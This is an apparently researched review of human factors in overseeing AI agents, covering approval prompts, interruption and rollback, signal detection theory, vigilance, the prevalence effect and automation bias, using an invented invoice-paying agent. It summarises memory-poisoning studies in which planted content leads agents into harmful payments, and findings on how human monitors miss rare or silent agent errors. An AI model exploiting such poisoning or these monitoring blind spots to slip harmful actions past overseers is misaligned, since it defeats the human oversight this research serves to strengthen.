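# Human factors in correcting AI agents: alerts, division of decisions, fatigue and the decision to make a system forget

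## What it means for a person to correct an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Usually a person, called the operator, supervises it. The operator has to notice when the agent is going wrong and correct it by refusing an action, stopping the run, finishing the work by hand, or reversing what the agent has already done. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines how accurately and quickly operators do this, and which features of a machine help or hinder them.

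### Tool calls, traces and memory

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it uses tools, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents this way. An agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for a payment tool, these are the payee, the amount and the account number). Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. This repeats until the task is finished, the agent asks a question, or somebody stops it.

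The trace is the record of these steps that the operator can see. It can include the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the arguments it passed to them and its intermediate outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this information is too dense and arrives too fast for most people to follow. They also warn that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove an action, so an operator can read the whole trace and still misunderstand why the agent acted.

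Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes it as a triple (S, W, R): a persistent store S, a write function W that turns the agent's current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function R that returns the stored entries matching a later query. Retrieval does not check where an entry came from. Since W may run months before R, an error stored in one session can cause harm in another, perhaps with a different person watching the agent.

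### The invoice agent

In an invented example, an office agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It reads each invoice from a shared mailbox, checks it against the order, looks up the supplier in its own notes and sends the payment through the company's bank. It keeps the notes between sessions. One of these notes is wrong, because it lists a new bank account for a supplier that hasn't changed banks or accounts. Somebody may have sent a fraudulent email, or the agent may have misread a genuine one. Either way, the supplier's next invoice will look normal and the agent will send the money to the wrong account.

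The operator can deny the payment, interrupt the run or delete the note, with different effects. Denying the payment saves the money today but leaves the note in place, so the agent is likely to propose the same payment next month. Deleting the note guards against that but doesn't recover a payment already made.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document that sets out a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details but loses the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The researchers wrote 310 test cases in which an attacker plants false or harmful content, and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content was stored in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the harm the case was designed to test. These results suggest that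 an agent will usually keep such content when it meets it, but they don't measure how often false notes turn up in a normal office, because the researchers made sure the planted content reached the agent.

### Four points of correction

An operator can approve or deny an action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it works, take over the work, or reverse the result afterwards.

The usual way to correct an agent before it acts is the approval prompt, which holds one proposed action until the operator allows or denies it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They argue that permissions settled in advance cannot replace these prompts completely, because new sub-goals come up during a task and nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will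 need to do. Operators can only catch errors that the prompt lets them see. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument at a lower level. If the invoice agent's prompt reads "pay the March invoice", it leaves out the account number, which is the only thing that is wrong. Showing the number would help, but the operator would still need the supplier's real number to compare it with. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

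Interrupting is harder in one respect, because the operator has to be watching and notice when to step in without a prompt. In Anthropic's usage data, people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced people in around 9%. Not all of those interruptions were corrections. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. An interruption can also leave a task half done. If an agent is stopped after sending eleven of twenty payments, somebody has to find out which eleven went out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt about emergency stop switches in general, at least for agents that act very fast or take irreversible actions.

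An operator who takes over does the rest of the job. For example, the clerk opens the bank's website and pays the invoices by hand. This requires more knowledge than denying a payment. The clerk can deny a payment just by seeing that something is wrong, but to take over, the clerk must know what the agent has already done and still be able to do the work. A supervisor can also step in without taking over the rest of the job. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test in a simulated back office where the supervisor, an AI model rather than a person, may once per run replace a pending irreversible action with a different one. The agent then sees the result and carries on alone.

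Afterwards, the operator can undo a single action or roll back, which means restoring an earlier version of a model, a memory store or a set of files and losing any good changes made since. The operator can also make the system forget, by methods that range from deleting a note to altering a trained model. Even deleting a note is not always simple. When Chen and colleagues asked the agents to clean up their own memories, using the same neutral request every time, the agents removed the bad content and kept the valid notes in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

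Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is only partly reassuring, because a Claude model made the classifications, nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, and an average over a million tool calls is a poor guide to an agent whose whole purpose is to send money. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers make actions easier to reverse by using drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task permits. For example, a payment is much easier to reverse while it is in a queue than after it has left the bank.

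Other papers classify human involvement differently. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on AI systems that act in the physical world, has five modes of human authority and separates approval of every action from approval only when an automated mode escalates a decision to a person. Two studies of people at work also include what people do before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found software developers setting limits for their agents and drafting plans with them, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, has a similar category called steering. Such preparation may well prevent more harm than any later step, but it isn't correction, because the agent has not yet done or proposed anything.

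### Whether the agent waits

At an approval prompt, the agent waits for a person to respond. If a clerk goes to lunch with a prompt on the screen, the invoices are paid late, but if the agent is running freely, the supplier's money may be gone by the time the clerk returns. Limits on human speed and lapses in attention therefore matter far more when the agent does not wait for approval. An alert, meaning any signal meant to get the operator's attention, can be used in either arrangement. But an alert about an irreversible payment that has already gone through only notifies the operator and gives them no control over it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* stresses this distinction between notification and control.

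As people get used to an agent, they seem to drift from oversight in which it waits for their approval to oversight in which it doesn't. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions rose as well, so Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy in which people stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people interrupted the right runs.

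Sometimes the agent creates a waiting point itself by stopping to ask. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that these stops may not come at the right moments. This kind of stop is little help with the invoice agent, which has a clear note with an account number and so no reason to ask.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a mixed arrangement, in which one action is held for human approval while the agent continues with all work that doesn't depend on that action's output. The office would keep paying its other suppliers while the clerk looks into the doubtful payment. This saves a lot of time, but it can let through other actions based on the same error. A second invoice from the same supplier doesn't depend on the outcome of the first payment, so the agent would pay it on the basis of the same false note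 unless that payment triggered its own prompt.

### Who the operator is

Today, the operator is usually the agent's own user. Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about this double role, in which the user pursues a goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what might follow from it. The user has the large advantage of knowing what they wanted. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for human involvement on this advantage, arguing that some instructions are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, however capable, because only the user has the missing information. But the user also wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be the person who benefits from the approval.

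A dedicated reviewer meets that condition. In the accounts office, this would be a colleague who releases payments that other people's agents have prepared. The reviewer has no deadline that depends on the invoice, but hasn't read the supplier's emails and may know only what the review screen shows.

The developer's on-call team is furthest from the task. These engineers respond when monitoring detects trouble across many customers' agents, and they can pause a service or restore an earlier version for everybody. They may see very little of any one office. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' software into sessions, so its study of that traffic examined tool calls one by one. Viewed alone, a payment to a supplier's new account looks like any other payment. An on-call team would probably never find the clerk's false note, but it might notice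 if the same fault appeared in a thousand offices in one afternoon.

### Four outcomes

Whoever the operator is, a decision about a single action or a single stored note can turn out in four ways.

| | The operator corrects | The operator does not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action or note** | Needed correction made: the clerk denies the payment to the false account | Needed correction missed (a miss): the payment goes out |
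| **Harmless action or note** | Needless correction (a false alarm): the clerk blocks a supplier that really has changed banks | Rightly left alone: a routine payment goes through |

Both errors do harm, so *ReplayRCA* tells its AI supervisor that two things count against it: letting the agent make a mistake, and intervening on an agent that was going to succeed, because the intervention can break good work. Without the second penalty, the best policy would be to block everything. An operator can avoid every miss by denying all payments, or every false alarm by approving them all, so neither rate means much without the other. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is hard to interpret for the same reason. It would be perfect if the rejected 3% were exactly the harmful actions, and terrible if all the harmful actions were approved.

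The table simplifies. A correction may come too late, or the operator may spot the problem but choose the wrong remedy, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for evaluations to measure the time taken, the quality of the intervention and the recovery as well as detection. It also matters what is counted, since a clerk who denies the payment but leaves the note has made one needed correction and missed another.

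### From radar screens to agents

Research on this kind of work is much older than AI agents. It began with people watching radar screens for rare signals, then moved on to pilots and operators in industrial control rooms. Mitchell and colleagues trace part of today's idea of a "human in the loop" to aviation. Their central worry is what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready to step in when help is most needed.

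Much of what we know about human attention comes from those older settings, and agents differ from them in speed, amount of text and how open-ended the tasks are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one user message set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100, and that the agent wrote 2,400 words per turn. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, while the median turn in Anthropic's earlier study lasted about 45 seconds. The comparison is rough, since it sets an average from one study against a median from another and a lot of the output is code that people skim, but a better one would be unlikely to close such a wide gap.

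The open-endedness may be the bigger difference. A radar operator knew what sort of signal to look for. Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends, as Wang and colleagues stress, on its context, and a list of forbidden commands can't settle that. The clerk's bad payment differs from a good one only in the digits of the account number, and the next error may have nothing to do with account numbers.

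## Detecting rare errors: sensitivity, threshold and vigilance

An operator who approves a bad payment may have seen nothing wrong with it, or may have had doubts and let it go. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to people on watch since the early 1960s, separates these two failures. It starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of harmful actions that the operator corrects, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of harmless actions that the operator corrects. The miss rate is 1 − H.

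### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every action seems wrong to the operator to some degree. Harmful actions tend to seem more wrong than harmless ones, but both vary and the two ranges overlap. In the standard version, how wrong the actions seem follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for each group, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how wrong an action must seem before the operator intervenes, measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

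The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the harmless curve peaks at −d′/2 and the harmful curve at +d′/2, then F and H are the parts of the two curves above the threshold. This gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, and therefore

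d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An operator with a positive c wants strong evidence before correcting, while one with a negative c corrects on weaker evidence. Some studies of AI advice count accepting a good output as the hit, which reverses the meaning of the sign of c.

In an invented test, two clerks, Amira and Ben, each review 100 payments to false accounts and 100 genuine ones.

| | Amira | Ben |
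|---|---|---|
| False payments denied (H) | 60% | 60% |
| Genuine payments denied (F) | 40% | 1% |
| z(H) and z(F) | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 and −2.33 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.5 | 2.58 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 1.04 |

Both clerks miss 40% of the false payments, but they need different help. Amira can hardly tell a false payment from a genuine one. To catch 90% of the false ones, she would also have to block about 78% of the genuine ones, so telling her to be stricter would help little. She needs better information, such as the supplier's confirmed account number beside the one on the invoice. Ben sees the difference well but acts only when he is nearly certain. If his sensitivity stayed the same and his threshold dropped to zero, he would catch 90% of the false payments and block 10% of the genuine ones. He might benefit from an easier way to act on a doubt, such as a button that holds a payment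 for a day.

### The cheapest threshold

Whether Ben is too cautious depends on how common false payments are and what each kind of error costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, an operator should correct an action whenever leaving it alone has the higher expected cost. This leads to a rule about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. The operator should correct when the ratio is above

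β* = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a needless correction / cost of a miss]

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the same quantities, for people and automated detectors alike. Suppose that 1% of payments are false and that a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless correction. Then β* is 99 × 1/100, or 0.99. The rarity of false payments and the high cost of missing one almost cancel out, so the operator should act as soon as the evidence points more towards harm than away from it.

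Ben's own ratio, exp(c × d′), is between 14 and 15. Among 1,000 payments of which ten are false, he misses four and blocks about ten good ones, which does as much harm as 410 needless corrections. At a neutral threshold he would miss one and block about 98 good ones, which would reduce the harm to that of about 198 needless corrections, even though most of his denials would be wrong. If a miss were only ten times as harmful as a needless correction, β* would be 9.9 and his present threshold would be roughly right.

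If only one payment in 10,000 is false and the costs stay the same, β* rises to about 100, and Ben's cheapest policy misses about 69% of the false payments. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that an operator is careless. To reduce misses without raising the total cost, the office has to improve Ben's sensitivity. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because the office must guess both the share of harmful actions and the cost of missing one.

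### The vigilance decrement

These calculations treat an operator's sensitivity and threshold as fixed, but people get worse at detecting rare events as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth discovered it while working for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second, usually for two hours, and press a key whenever it made an occasional double step. After half an hour, performance had dropped by about 10 to 15%. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement in Mackworth's studies, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

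The signals in such tasks are very rare. A modern version in *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation* has 12 double steps among 3,442 movements in half an hour, or about one in 290.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people demand more evidence as time passes, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity falls. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman suggested that the answer depends on the task. He played people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to remember. Hits and false alarms declined in every condition, a sign of rising thresholds, but sensitivity fell only when people had to compare loudness from memory at the fast rate.

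A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread than Parasuraman's account predicts. It covered 42 studies with 138 conditions, and sensitivity declined in the vast majority of them. The average difference between the first and last periods of the watch was 0.71 times a measure of the random variation in the scores. The figure was 0.91 for slow sensory tasks that required no comparison from memory, where Parasuraman's account predicts no loss, though only seven conditions were of this kind.

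Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss comes from how researchers measure it. A rising threshold should reduce both hits and false alarms, but many people on watch already make almost no false alarms. If somebody's true d′ stays at 4.2 while a rising threshold lowers their hit rate from 90% to 70%, their false-alarm rate should fall from about 0.18% to 0.01%. A test with 200 harmless items will usually record no false alarms either time. A rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers replace it with a small figure, commonly the rate for half a false alarm, which here is 0.25%. The calculated d′ then drops from 4.1 to 3.3, although the person can tell the items apart as well as before. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, also warn that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates.

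To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, the threshold still rose but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence, and reject the claim that sensitivity never falls.

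Some people on watch may have stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming makes neither hits nor false alarms, which in the statistics resembles a rising threshold combined with falling sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed a large study with a method that estimates such lapses separately, they found evidence of lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity that the earlier analysis had suggested. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because displaying an account number more clearly doesn't help an operator who isn't looking at the screen.

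### Depletion, boredom and expectation

The causes of the decrement are also unsettled. According to resource theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. According to underload theories, it is too dull to hold attention, so people's minds wander or they respond mindlessly. Operators need rest or an easier task if resource theories are right, but may need more to do if underload theories are.

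There is some evidence for both exhaustion and boredom. In several kinds of task, sensitivity falls further when events come faster, as one would expect if the work is exhausting. But Mackworth's telephone call revived people without giving them much rest, which fits better with boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes another view, in which motivation and effort lead people to raise their thresholds. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in a mixture that varies with the situation. That seems the safest reading, though it offers little help in designing a review job.

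People may also report fewer signals as a watch goes on because they start out expecting too many and then learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is right, tiredness and boredom don't cause all of the decrement, and a rested operator who already expects no trouble could have a high threshold from the start.

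### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

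The evidence here is clearer than for the vigilance decrement. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while its effect on sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

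Part of the shift is reasonable. If the share of harmful cases drops from 50% to 1% and the consequences of each outcome stay the same, β* becomes 99 times as high, so an operator should demand more evidence. The shift is a problem when a miss does so much harm that the threshold should have stayed low.

Feedback after every decision made the shift larger, by 0.97 standard deviations in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. They attribute this to the fact that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Operators of agents are probably often in that position. The clerk hears nothing after an ordinary payment, and may not hear about a false one until the real supplier complains weeks later.

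The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting test cases, but mostly for the kinds of target they had planted.

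### Applying the theory to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well a person detects the system's errors, and the threshold reflects how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both. They treat unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can count hits or false alarms. Agents raise the same problem, since an agent that deletes old drafts while tidying a folder may have done harm or exactly what its user wanted.

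In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) identify three conditions for successful monitoring: the right information has to be available, and the operator has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Any of these conditions could fail for the clerk with the false payment. The prompt may leave out the account number, the number may be buried in a long trace, or the clerk may notice the new number and assume that the supplier has changed banks. Each of these would reduce sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues also discuss what operators need to intervene, including authority, willingness and an intervention that doesn't take too much effort. Without these, even an operator who has seen the error may behave like Ben.

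Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this approach in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, some of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw the AI's recommendation than for people who had no help, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Sensitivity and accuracy did not differ significantly, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change in threshold. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

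Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which may be too strong. Their c measures how readily people said that a theme was present, not how readily they corrected the AI. Unaided participants were also very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that made their decisions worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The best threshold also depends on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can make them worse when it is less accurate.

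### From clock hands to commands

Watching a reliable agent is much like the task Mackworth gave his volunteers, since the work is repetitive and errors are rare. But anyone looking at the clock at the right moment can see a double step, whereas whether an agent's command is harmful often depends on its context. Mitchell and colleagues point out that operators have to judge each decision as experts in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. Knowledge and memory therefore probably limit operators' sensitivity at least as much as alertness does.

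Unlike most laboratory volunteers, operators can also look for more evidence. Amira can telephone the supplier, which takes a few minutes but makes her d′ for that payment much higher than 0.5. The basic theory includes only two responses, to correct or not to correct. It leaves out the decision to check, which may be the most useful one she makes.

Unlike a clock hand, an agent's trace can also contain arguments for the action it describes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether elaborate traces make errors harder to see or make the reader more suspicious, and finds a shift in the reader's threshold. But the overseers it tested were language models, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for people.

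Studies with more realistic material are still small. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops didn't measure sensitivity (d′) or threshold (c). In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing actual agent traces missed small errors with large effects.

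*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest to the rare-error problem. Its participants supervised agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which gave no obvious sign of error. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, which is fair given the small numbers. The failure may have briefly made errors seem more common and so lowered participants' thresholds, or it may have revived their attention as Mackworth's telephone call did. The resolution rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't include false alarms on correct work. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of one round did not correct their confidence in the next.

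## Accepting what the agent proposes: automation bias and complacency

Unlike the clock in Mackworth's experiments, an agent suggests an answer, because every approval prompt contains a proposed action. This can lead to two errors, which psychologists call automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, Amira might see that the account number in the agent's payment differs from the one the supplier confirmed, but pay anyway because the agent is usually right. Complacency is checking the system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, as Amira would if she approved the payment without looking at the account number.

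Both definitions depend on what is warranted, so accepting a proposal with little scrutiny isn't always a mistake. A clerk has good reason to trust a payment to a supplier if the bank has just confirmed the supplier's account. To show that somebody is biased, researchers need to know how good the advice usually is and how well the person would have done alone. Many studies measure only one of these.

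Anchoring and habituation can also lead people to accept what an agent proposes. Anchoring keeps people's judgements close to the first answer they see, even if it came from a colleague. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. A researcher quoted there calls this a form of automation bias, though an effect of order fits anchoring at least as well. Habituation is a weakened response to a repeated signal, and it could lead a clerk to click through the fiftieth prompt of the day even if she distrusts the agent. Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and habituation can all end in the same click on "allow", so a log of approvals doesn't show which one was responsible.

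### Commission and omission

People make an error of commission when they follow a system's wrong output, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. A clerk who approves the payment to the false account makes an error of commission. If the agent also flags suspicious invoices, a clerk who overlooks a forged one because it has no flag makes an error of omission.

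Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. For half of the students, an automated aid announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

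| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six. The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it got about 11 more events right when it worked, and about six fewer right on the 12 events where it failed. If errors on those 12 events did twice as much harm as the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

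The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They could have checked it by glancing at another part of the screen, but the joystick task needed constant attention. So people can know that a system makes mistakes, have the means to check it, and still follow it when it is wrong.

Experienced people make these errors too. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some professional pilots later "remembered" seeing instrument readings that would have supported their decisions but had not been there. A pilot's report of checking the instruments is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

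Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. In their account, complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. They also concluded that training, instructions and working in a team do not reliably prevent automation bias. Some people in those studies followed the system even after looking at information that contradicted it, so a rule requiring operators to open the relevant record would not help such people much.

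### Professionals with faulty advice

Unlike cockpit aids, which gave short instructions, language models can give reasons for a wrong answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of how this affects physicians, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

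Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, where it would be about 28 points. The trial's abstract attributes the difference to automation bias. But nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so some of the difference may have arisen because the second group lacked correct advice on those three cases, rather than because faulty advice led physicians to abandon correct diagnoses.

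In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question alone before seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

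In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They did so in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and a wrong answer that is plausible to begin with may also come with more convincing sources.

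The answers that physicians abandoned don't by themselves show that they trusted the system too much, because giving way may have been reasonable. In 219 decisions, either the physician or the system was right but not both. The system was right in 171 of these, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141. If they had always accepted the system's answer, their overall accuracy would have been about 87.5%, higher than they achieved by choosing when to follow it. The questions came from existing medical question sets, which may have been in the model's training data, so its advantage could be smaller with real patients.

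When a system is less accurate, its advice can cause more wrong switches than right ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off, 29 times to the right side and 38 times to the wrong one. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 wrong switches divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and this error was impossible. The rate in Chanda and colleagues' study would be about 2% if calculated the same way, but 35% if calculated only from decisions in which the physician had been right and the system wrong.

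### Silent defects

These physicians had formed an opinion before they saw the advice, but people who supervise a coding agent often see only finished work. *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment on silent defects from the section on rare errors, had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Participants' code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The code with silent defects passed these checks, while the code that visibly failed did not and came with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

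In one task, the agent's function for adding up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They improved because they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. They did not check more often, as about 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second included some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. The totals depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, as participants caught the refund error in 75% of attempts but a scheduling error in only 8%.

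In six of the 43 misses, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, the participant tested for a plausible but different problem, and in another five, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. In the remaining four, the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Most of the misses came from too little relevant checking, which fits complacency. The five misread results may only show a lack of programming skill, but they resemble the cases in Parasuraman and Manzey's review where people looked at contrary evidence and followed the system anyway.

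More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A person can therefore delegate to agents often without getting better at finding the agents' mistakes.

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had caught a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, on the task where they caught it. These ratings were not comparable between people, so a manager could not use them to rank operators.

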